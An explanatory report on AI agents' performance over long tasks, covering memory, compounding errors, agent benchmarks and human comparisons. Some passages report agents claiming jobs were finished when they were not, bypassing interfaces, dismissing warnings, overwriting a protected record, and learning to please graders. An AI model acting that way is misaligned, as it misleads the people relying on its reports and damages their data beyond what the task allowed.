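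With Claude Opus 4.6 as the watcher, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. When Opus 4.6 also did the work, the gains were 2.4 and 2.5 points. The first gain amounts to 39 successes instead of 37 on 85 tasks, which could easily be chance. Much of Sonnet's gain may have come from having a stronger model look over its work, rather than from memory. In a separate comparison on τ²-Bench, a watcher with no store of memories raised the overall result to 60.8%, against 61.2% for the full version.

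Another remedy replaces the notes with a record of how the task has developed. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Organization*, store this record as a tree. Each action adds a point to the current branch, and when part of the job is finished, the agent sees a summary instead of the individual steps. The system checks the summary against the original steps. If it finds an error, it returns to the point before the mistake and starts a new branch, so the faulty steps no longer affect the work. If the organiser's first choice of hall falls through, the agent would go back to the point before that booking, keep the list of speakers and abandon the plans that depended on the hall. On MemoryArena, this method scored 7.8 to 20.4 points higher than competing systems and used 55.1% fewer tokens than an agent that keeps the entire history.

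In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address this problem by having the agent keep an explicit list of its current beliefs, the evidence for each, and what it still needs to find out and do. A separate check looks for contradictions after every update. In the conference example, the list would contain both "speaker can't eat gluten" and "caterer not yet told". The unfinished item would stay in view until week nine, and when the speaker withdrew, the agent could replace it with a question about her colleague.

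Their system came first on four benchmarks with each of three models. Its largest gains over the strongest rival were 22.68% on simulated household tasks and 37.89% on a fault diagnosis test. These gains are relative, so a 38% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 55%.

Other researchers store promises separately from other information. In *WorldLines*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) designed a memory for household robots that keeps a list of commitments and marks each stored fact as fresh, stale, uncertain or contradicted. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) reports that small models with a structured list of things to do later outperformed large models in more elaborate setups. The professional organiser's form serves roughly the same purpose as these lists.

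### Whether the model has to learn on the job

None of these remedies changes the working model's weights. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of long tasks that information can persist in the context, in an outside store or in the weights. People have no equivalent of fixed weights, because experience changes the brain as they work. This difference is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories when they compared it with a well-educated adult.

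In a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for changing a model's weights. He wrote that human employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, learn from their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that written notes capture this poorly. He compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each new student read the notes of the last one who failed. Software may be an exception, since much of a programmer's work already exists as text.

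There is strong evidence for relying on text to remember facts. Given the right messages, GPT-5.6-Luna could do every task in DolphinBench, so its failures in the real test came mostly from not storing or finding those messages. Several years of one user's messages would fit in a million-token window. Text is also easier to control. If the coeliac speaker asks the committee to delete her medical information, removing a line from a file is much easier than removing the information from a model's weights. Training on new material can also damage what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

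DolphinBench can't settle the question for skills, though. It includes only tasks that a model could do after reading the relevant text, so it excludes anything that text can't teach. For example, text may not fully teach what an organiser learns over four conferences about which sponsors will pay late.

As a compromise, developers are also trying to train models in advance to handle their memory well. According to Salle and colleagues, Cursor includes summarising in the training of its programming model. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to be the watcher. Without reminders, the main agent averaged 0.709 on a set of command-line tasks. The watcher's reminders lowered that score to 0.693 before this training and raised it to 0.734 afterwards. The model learned when a reminder is useful, while the facts of each job stayed in the notes.

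For a single ten-week conference, good notes and a standing instruction to check them are probably enough, since most things the organiser needs to remember can each be written in a sentence. The case for learning by updating the model's weights is stronger for the fifth year in the same job. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent all the notes from four conferences and having it organise the fifth alongside the person who ran the other four.

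## Carrying out hundreds of steps without lasting errors

Over a long job, the damage from mistakes depends less on how often they happen than on how long they go uncorrected. Even with good notes, an organiser can type 14 June instead of 15 June in an invitation. If she spots the mistake the next morning, she sends a correction and loses ten minutes, but if nobody spots it for a month, speakers buy train tickets for the wrong day.

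### How small errors add up

Suppose a job takes 318 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of an error that spoils the final result. An agent would then get the right result only about 4% of the time (0.99^318).

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error, and 0.999³¹⁸ is about 73%. For a job of n steps, an error rate e, and a share c of errors that the agent repairs in time, the formula is

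success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With 318 steps and a 1% error rate, it gives these results:

| Errors caught and repaired | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 97% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth would also raise success to 73%, so avoiding errors and repairing them have the same effect in the formula. In practice, repair is usually easier to improve. To make fewer errors, the agent has to do all 318 steps better, while a single comparison of the badges with the registration list can reveal mistakes from weeks of typing. A worker who errs on 3% of steps but repairs 97% of those errors succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 20% for one who errs on 1% of steps and repairs half of the errors.

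The formula assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, but real errors cluster. If half of all jobs are easy enough to do without errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average is still 1% per step, but about 50% of jobs succeed instead of 4%.

Clustering also makes errors harder to repair. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would together miss only 1%. But an agent that misread the conference date in week one will probably compare every later document with the wrong date, so a second check will miss the error too. The percentages in the table illustrate how errors build up and don't predict any particular agent's results.

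### An hour and a half at a computer

The figure of 318 steps comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of 108 office tasks on a computer that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim back travel expenses by reading the policy, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges and copying employee details from an old claim. A new email changes the claim partway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency.

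Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (requests such as a click or a command) per task. GPT-5.5 made about 150, so the number depends on the agent as well as the task. The scoring program checks the final result against an average of 27 checkpoints. An agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task in full, and otherwise gets partial credit.

The best agent at the test's release in June, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and earned 54.8% partial credit. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with a 54.8% chance, it would have passed all 27 less than once in ten million attempts. It passed them all on about one task in five, so its errors were heavily concentrated in particular tasks.

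Agents fully completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and no agent in this comparison finished any that take over 163 minutes. Length was only part of the difficulty, since 44.4% of the tasks that take people under half an hour were still hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy.

Yuan and colleagues had two annotators work through every task to confirm that it was possible. They used the annotators' times but did not score them, so there is no human score to compare with the 20.6%. The students who took the original OSWorld failed more than a quarter of its tasks, which typically take about two minutes, so an ordinary graduate would probably also miss at least one checkpoint on many of these longer tasks.

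#### Where the agents went wrong

Yuan and colleagues read the agents' runs and found five recurring problems, including agents losing instructions or overlooking new ones. In a purchasing task, a chat message replaced an earlier rule while the agent was working, but the agent kept following the old one. Agents also forgot details they had gathered early, as the section on memory would suggest.

Some errors came from slow reactions. Agents see the screen as a series of still pictures, so when an advertisement drifted across a booking page, one agent clicked where the close button had been. People follow a moving button without thinking. Other errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge. One agent built a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, and the result looked right but had the wrong dimensions.

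The last problem was checking. Agents submitted expense claims with wrong or missing details, and sometimes noticed a fault without changing their plan. About a tenth of their activity was verification, but recovery and repair together were less than 7%. This suggests that noticing an error and repairing it are separate abilities, though without the same figures for people it doesn't establish that agents check too little. If an agent notices 90% of its errors but repairs only two thirds of those, it repairs 60% overall, and by the formula it would succeed 28% of the time.

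#### The newest scores

Scores have risen quickly since June. The *OSWorld 2.0* page from Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, includes newer models, and Steel.dev, which tracks such results, lists how the runs differ. The latest figures from a developer are in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which uses a later version of the test and reports only partial-credit scores.

| Model | Completed in full | Partial credit | Source |
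|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev, from Anthropic's own run |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 79.5% | Anthropic, OSWorld 2.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | 81.5% | Anthropic, OSWorld 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 89.3% | Anthropic, OSWorld 2.1 |

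These rows are not strictly comparable. An August release changed some tasks and their grading, and Anthropic made further changes for its run of Fable 5.1. The OSWorld 2.1 scores cover only an offline subset of the tasks. Snorkel AI also lists a second run of Opus 5 at the same effort, which completed 31.4% of tasks in full, 13 points below the first. But the improvement is much too large for these differences to explain. Opus 5 finished 44% of tasks and earned 77.7% partial credit, so Fable 5.2, which earned 89.3%, very probably finishes more than half.

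On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional work, Snorkel AI puts GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate at 47.5% and Fable 5.2's at 46.9%.

The cost per completed task has also fallen. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per task completed in full. A person paid METR's minimum of $50 an hour would cost about $80 for 1.6 hours. Steel.dev lists a newer agent from Simular, another company involved in the test, that completes 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. Someone still has to check which results are right, and that can easily cost more than the agent.

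### A year of one company's books

An error in office tasks like these harms one result, but a bookkeeping error can carry over into the next month's work. At the end of each month, an accountant "closes the books" by recording every transaction and making sure the balances match outside records such as bank statements. January's closing balances are then February's opening balances. If an agent enters a customer's 5,000 invoice twice in January, the amount owed to the company will appear 5,000 too high in every later month until somebody notices.

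Tammy Lee's *AI In Accounting* reports that Penrose Labs tested this with AccountingBench, published in summer 2025. The researchers used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and compared the models' results with a certified accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, but they drifted further away as the months passed.

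How fast such a drift grows depends on whether the errors cancel out. Twelve monthly errors of 1% of a balance add up to 12% if they are all in the same direction, but to about 3.5% (the square root of 12) if their directions are random. An agent that looks up how it recorded last month's payment and copies it will repeat any mistake in the same direction.

These models are long outdated. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also call their CEO-Bench test a first step, with a narrow set of decisions in a largely stable setting. Because Penrose Labs took the accountant's figures as the standard, its test couldn't reveal the accountant's mistakes.

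Later tests have found a similar gap between single entries and the full close. Chun, the finance chief of DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, reports that the company tested 19 models on 101 accounting tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 79.2%, while the older GPT-4 scored 39.8%. ERP News reports that models exceeded 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but did far worse on the month-end close. Errors compounding over many steps would produce roughly this pattern, though the close also requires harder thinking.

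More than 40 accounting professionals, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote and solved the tasks in Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* (2026). Mercor found that a model may correctly identify a discrepancy early, then leave it out of its final entry or contradict it. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of 79.2% of Fable 5's failures and 75.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Mercor concludes that better retrieval would not be enough. But each task takes place in a fictional company frozen at the end of one month. The benchmark therefore lacks the most valuable feature of the 2025 test, which made a model start February from its own January figures.

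### Stopping too early or too late

In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues list declaring a job done when it is only half finished as one of agents' typical failures. The June results from OSWorld 2.0 give an idea of how common it was. GPT-5.5 could take up to 500 steps per task but took about 95 on average, so at most 19% of its runs can have used all 500. It completed 13% of the tasks. At least two thirds of its runs therefore ended with the work unfinished and steps left.

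Some of those runs may have crashed, and in others the agent may have reported that it failed, so this is not a count of false reports. Raising the step limit did not help GPT-5.5, which completed 13% of the tasks with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

Newer models can also fail to stop when they have finished a task. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) average 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, but it sometimes continued with irrelevant actions for more than 50 steps after meeting every subgoal. Any of these actions could undo work that was already correct.

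An organiser can't tell from the agent's final message which of these cases occurred. The agent could write "All 40 speakers have confirmed" whether it counted the replies or only sent the requests. She would do better to ask for the list of replies, which she can compare with the programme in a few minutes.

### How people and agents find their mistakes

People often find errors by going back to the purpose of the work. An organiser checking the lunch plan may ask whether 200 people can collect their food from one table in 45 minutes. The answer can be no even if every field in the plan is correct. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 were weak at this. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly. The file changed as planned, but the edit overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved orders below it, so the company lost a record.

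Colleagues catch errors that a person can't see in their own work, because the colleagues haven't made the same assumptions. An agent's nearest equivalent is to ask the user. When a student visa application lacked evidence of funding, weaker agents submitted it incomplete instead of asking for the document. On the tasks that required asking the user, Opus 4.7 scored 52.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 43.1, but there were only six such tasks.

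People also stop when something looks odd, such as a hall quoting half last year's price. Yuan and colleagues saw agents continue instead. One noticed that a computer had only about 398 MB free and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway. Another repeatedly force-quit an office program and dismissed its document recovery warnings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs. People click through warnings too, and nobody has measured how often they would on these tasks.

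#### What added checks achieve

Asking a model to recheck its work is the easiest check, but Chen and colleagues conclude from the research that self-correction does not reliably improve a model's reasoning unless the model has something external to check against. An agent that wrote down the wrong conference date will find its notes consistent when it rereads them, but it has a real chance of finding the mistake if it opens the signed contract with the hall.

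Two experiments from earlier sections indicate roughly how large the benefit is. The final check that Zheng and colleagues added to GLM-5.2 recovered about 14% of the points the model had been losing. When Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 monitor the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet recovered 13% of its lost points on command-line tasks and 15% on customer service.

These shares are far below the nine in ten that would raise the chance of success on a 318-step job from 4% to 73%. They aren't measurements of the c in the formula, since an agent also loses points on things it can't do, which checking doesn't fix. They do suggest that an unreliable agent remains unreliable when a checker is added. Some of the improvement since then has probably come from models checking their own work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 does this and flags results that don't reproduce. A model that checks throughout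 a job has more chances to catch an error early than one that checks only at the end.

People who do long work carefully combine several kinds of check, as in the making of OSWorld 2.0. A second annotator reviewed each proposed task, a coding agent wrote tests for the scoring, two people solved the task in full, and several AI agents then attempted it. The agents' runs exposed gaps in the scoring that the people had not anticipated. The August release still changed some tasks and their grading, which suggests that a few mistakes remained after all these checks.

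## Getting better with more time on the same problem

Some work can still improve after every mistake is gone. Suppose the conference has 40 talks to fit into four rooms over two days, and the organiser wants as few guests as possible to have two talks they like at the same time. She can count the clashes in a timetable, swap two talks and count again, but she can't tell when she has found the best arrangement. The result depends on how long she keeps going and what she learns as she does. With an extra day, she might have a new idea. An agent might too, or it might only try more variations on the timetable it already has.

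### The best of many tries

Extra time helps even a worker who learns nothing. Suppose an agent makes a timetable from scratch every hour, remembers nothing between attempts and keeps whichever one has the fewest clashes. Another copy of the agent does the same for longer. If the first copy makes k timetables and the second makes m, each of the k + m timetables is equally likely to be the best of all, because they come from the same process. Leaving ties aside, the chance that the first copy has the best one is

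k / (k + m)

Eight tries therefore beat one try eight times out of nine, and beat four tries two times out of three.

Elo ratings, best known from chess, turn win rates like these into points. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the chance that A beats B is

10^(R_A/400) / (10^(R_A/400) + 10^(R_B/400))

This matches the first formula when 10^(R/400) is proportional to the number of tries, which gives

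R = 400 × log₁₀ k + a constant

Each doubling of the time adds about 120 points, whether from one hour to two or from one week to two. On a chart with time on a logarithmic scale, a worker who only retries therefore moves along a straight line. A worker who learns should rise above the line, because the ninth timetable makes use of what went wrong in the first eight. A worker who gets stuck falls below it, because nine small variations on one bad timetable are little better than a single try.

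### Two weeks on one puzzle

In 2026 researchers used this line to compare agents with people. They chose a two-week contest that AtCoder, a Japanese website for programming competitions, ran in 2022, before programming agents were in general use. Contestants wrote programs that start from a few dots on a grid and add more by completing rectangles, and dots far from the centre earned higher scores. Nobody knows the best possible score, and contestants could submit better programs throughout the two weeks.

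The researchers gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and to GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent had five separate 24-hour runs and, like the contestants, could submit programs and see their scores. If an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed its session. They then compared the agents' best scores so far with those of the top 10 and top 50 contestants, and converted the win rates into Elo ratings.

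The agents improved quickly for a few hours and levelled off within a day, although a single run could use up to 100 million tokens. The top contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days and finished far ahead. By the end of the day, the agents were gaining less than independent retries would have given them, while the contestants gained more than independent retries would have given them over the longer period.

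The researchers' selection of people exaggerates the contrast. They took contestants from the final standings, so the sample leaves out anyone who led on day two and then stopped working, and is bound to include those who improved late. This can't explain why the agents' scores levelled off, but that result comes from one puzzle and ten runs, and the agents had only one of the fourteen days. Both models are also out of date. People who finish in the top 50 of such a contest are exceptional specialists, so the result doesn't show what a typical graduate would do with two weeks.

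### Half a day on 134 problems

A much broader test shows the same flattening. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, a project of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, collected 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematical proof and games. They put the work an expert would need at 57.2 hours on average, and at 320 hours for the longest task. An agent can test its work locally and submit it as often as the rules allow to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. Every run lasts at least 12 hours. These are the average scores out of 100, counting the best result so far:

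| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Zhu and colleagues found that one formula fits all five models closely:

score = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

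Here t is the running time, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. METR fits the same S-shaped curve to its tasks, except that this one rises with the agent's running time instead of falling with task length. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first six and a half hours, it predicted the scores for the remaining hours to within about a point.

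The formula gives a rough estimate of how much an extra day would add to a score. Fitted to Opus 4.8's scores at two, four and eight hours, it has a ceiling of about 54 and reaches half of that in about 50 minutes. It predicts 51.3 for twelve hours, which matches the measured score, and about 53 for 36 hours. The extra day would add about two points, compared with 39 in the first two hours. The 36-hour estimate is tentative, because Zhu and colleagues say the fitted ceiling holds for the range of times they measured and isn't an absolute limit. However, the same kind of curve also fitted their longer runs, in which some agents worked for 28 hours on 80 tasks and for 72 hours on 18 tasks.

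Averages don't show how uneven progress on a single problem can be. One agent running on GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. After its broad changes stopped helping, it worked out from the judge's comments that one part of the analysis was limiting its score, and the largest jump of the run came in the fifth hour. Stopping the agent during the flat stretch before that jump would have saved some money but lost most of the improvement.

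#### Whether the agents learned anything

Zhu and colleagues tested whether scores rise over time only because of luck and many submissions. They gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked straight through and kept its files and the judge's comments. In the other, it made six fresh starts of two hours each, and only the best result counted. It scored 43.0 working straight through and 36.1 with fresh starts, so it was using what it had found out earlier in the run.

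This doesn't contradict the AtCoder result, since the agents there also did well early in the day. But two hours is a short time for such tasks, and three four-hour attempts might have done better than six two-hour ones. Performance also depends on how much of the record the model can see. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored about 4 to 6 points more with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000, even though it could keep notes in files in both cases. Notes seem to help less once the problem changes, at least for small models. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, found that saved notes did little for small models on unfamiliar kinds of puzzles, while training that changed the models' weights did help.

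Newer models learn faster within a run. Zhu and colleagues picked 18 tasks on which all the models began at about the same low score and measured how much each model gained in two hours. That gain grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and overall it has doubled about every three months. This trend can't continue for long because scores are capped at 100, and a large gain in the first two hours doesn't guarantee progress on the third day.

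Zhu and colleagues have no such curve for people. The 57.2 hours are a record of expert effort, with no intermediate scores, so EdgeBench can't show whether a person would gain more than an agent from the same extra day.

### When a person becomes the better buy

METR (2026) compares the two curves by cost, defining an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

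Suppose a person improves a program by 1% for every $2,500 of working time, while an agent improves it by 1% for the first $500, another 0.3% for the next $500, and 0.1% for every $500 after that.

| Money spent | Agent's total gain | Person's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| $3,000 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| $5,500 | 2.2% | 2.2% |

In the example, the expenditure horizon is $5,500, but it makes sense to switch from the agent to the person after the first $1,000, because each further $500 buys a 0.1% improvement from the agent and 0.2% from the person. The agent's first $1,000 buys a 1.3% improvement that would have cost $3,250 in human labour, so using the agent saves $2,250. METR calls this amount the cost saving and points out that it is closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, though harder to estimate.

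METR also asks why someone who can buy a 1% gain from an agent for $500 wouldn't run it twice. It answers that an agent may be able to find only some kinds of improvement, as a person without a ladder can pick only the low apples. If so, a second run would look for improvements that the first had already found.

METR measured this on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Assuming a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human work, the models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR remeasured the results. Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, or one to two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer would accept around 70% of their ideas but called most of them "fiddling with knobs". METR also had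 to prod the agents to continue, because they often declared the job finished before they had tried very hard.

The horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true price could plausibly be well above $2,500. METR left out the time contributors spend thinking about and discussing ideas, which one of the two it interviewed estimated at about 500 hours in a year. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per record that the two reported. METR also counted the agents' computing costs but not the people's. Contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records, while the agents had 32 expensive processors running continuously,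 and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR calls its own harness inefficient but doubts that a more efficient one would change the horizons dramatically.

Newer models may well have passed these figures. The Decoder notes that METR left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and several stronger models have followed those. Two later results suggest that newer models would do better, though neither is an expenditure horizon. METR found in November that models usually match or beat skilled people on its optimisation tasks, and Opus 5.5 chose its experiments more economically. If models improve enough, the expenditure horizon will stop working as a measure, because the agent's curve will stay above the person's at every budget.

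### Games without instructions

The people in these comparisons are all specialists, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs yearly AI competitions, tested members of the public. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels add new rules or combine old ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible.

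The Foundation invited 486 people from many professions, not selected for any skill, to 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid each of them $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of about ten players completed every level.

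Because of how ARC Prize selected the games, its statement that people can solve 100% of them means that somebody solved each game, not that most people did. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

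Agents earn their score by using few actions. For each level that an agent completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median number among the people who completed the level. If people needed 10 actions, an agent that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. Thinking between moves costs nothing. Later levels count for more, and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The Foundation caps the credit for beating people at 115%, so that one clever shortcut can't make up for several poor levels.

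The baseline h leaves out everyone who got stuck, just as METR's task times leave out people who gave up. A score of 100% therefore means an agent plays like a typical successful player on every level, and an ordinary tester would score far below that.

At release in March 2026 no model reached 1%. The best scores rose quickly after that:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
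| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its hidden reasoning as well | 99.9% |

The figures between release and GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and from The Decoder, which reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no earlier model had solved. The last two rows are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At maximum effort and with its hidden reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than agents even after agents could finish the games.

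#### How people and agents worked out the rules

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, had 64 paid participants think aloud as they played the public games, and compared them with published records of agents. People were content with a rough idea of a rule. Half of the 144 successful human games contained a rough description of this kind, against 14.3% of 119 successful agent runs. One player said that an enemy followed the player's path, and planned a detour to lure it away without working out how long it took to react. An agent facing an enemy in the same game wrote down five coordinates of the enemy's patrol and timed the round trip at eight moves. People also explored with no particular theory in mind more often than agents did.

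People later corrected 11 of the 15 wrong conclusions they voiced about the rules, and agents corrected 451 of 593, about three quarters in both cases. Fifteen is a small number, and people don't say everything they think. The sample also includes only people who succeeded, so we can't tell from it how the others went wrong.

### Model, harness or budget

In the games, better models account for most of the change, and the harness for much of the rest. With a harness that lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself, scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% within months. The model that scored 62.7% reached 99.9% with the other harness in the table, which keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the record when it grows long. At low effort the difference was larger, 17.5% against 98.0%. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again.

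Earlier harnesses helped much less evenly. When the Foundation tried one that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6's score went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. Gains from a harness are good evidence about learning only if the harness also helps with unfamiliar games. The later harness meets that standard better because it uses general features of OpenAI's own products.

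Training may also account for part of the gain. The Foundation believes that its earlier puzzles were used to train leading models, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning without being told it. The official ARC-AGI-3 scores come from private games, which makes copying unlikely, but developers have had months to train models on similar games of their own. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, and it stresses that the games have fixed rules and clear endings. Successful players also needed a median of only 8.1 minutes per game, so the result shows that agents can learn quickly in an unfamiliar setting but is little evidence of how they would perform on a project lasting weeks.

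Whether models or people cost less depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt. On ordinary tasks, agents are cheaper. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. At that rate, an employer could buy about 33 model attempts for the price of one human attempt, but the extra attempts are worth less than that suggests because a model often fails the same task every time.

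The gap on the AtCoder puzzle is the one most likely to remain, but also the least well measured. Agents two generations newer might keep improving for longer, or level off at a score the contestants never reached. Testing this would require a new contest lasting the full two weeks, with several current models and people the researchers choose before it starts, ideally including some ordinary graduates. On the ARC games, people who did not succeed within 20 minutes had typically stopped after less than five, although they could have continued and had $5 to gain. Agents also stop early, but a harness can tell them to continue at any hour, which a human organiser probably would not do for people.

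## Judging quality when there is no quick feedback

The organiser can count the clashes in her timetable, but she cannot choose between two opening panels by counting. She has to book one in week four and finds out in week ten whether the audience liked it. She never finds out how they would have liked the other one. Choosing well in such cases takes judgement, which researchers often call taste when the choice is between research projects.

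### Why judgement is slow to learn

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score each attempt immediately, as it can with code. When a model chooses a research project, the outcome is not known for a year or two. That outcome also depends on how the project was carried out, including its budget and the skill of the people who did the work.

Marks that show only success or failure also teach slowly. Suppose an organiser picks the better of two panels 60% of the time, and she wants to know whether this is skill or luck. The standard error is the typical size of a deviation caused by chance. For somebody who guesses n times between two options, the standard error of the success rate is

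0.5 / √n

At n = 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 60% success rate would be two standard errors above guessing. Somebody who books one opening panel a year would need 100 years to collect that many results. Real organisers learn faster because they see more than whether a panel succeeded. They notice when people start leaving the room, and they can ask them why.

Developers could ask experts to grade a model's work instead of waiting for results, but the model then learns to produce whatever pleases the experts. If a conference committee rewarded an agent for programmes that looked good on paper, the committee might get well-described panels that turned out to be dull.

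The same difficulty affects tests. Naam argues that researchers favour clear-cut tasks over messy real-life work because a machine can mark them. As a result, the work that is hardest to mark has the fewest scores, and those scores come from small and unusual tests.

### Two ways of scoring a choice

Researchers can score a choice by what happened later. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project, measured how quickly research papers collected citations. Models read summaries of two papers at a time and predicted which would collect citations faster. Leading models of the time were quite bad at this. The project's researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure. A paper can collect them quickly because its subject is fashionable or because many people want to refute it.

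The other way is to ask experts which option is better and count how often the model agrees. This gives an answer within days, but a model that judges better than the experts loses a point each time they are wrong. Suppose one option really is better, the experts pick it with probability q and the model picks it with probability m. If their mistakes are independent,

agreement = qm + (1 − q)(1 − m)

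A model that is always right scores only 80% when graded against experts who are right 80% of the time. Two such experts would agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions if their errors were independent.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scored models by their agreement with experts on AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems. The study started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions.

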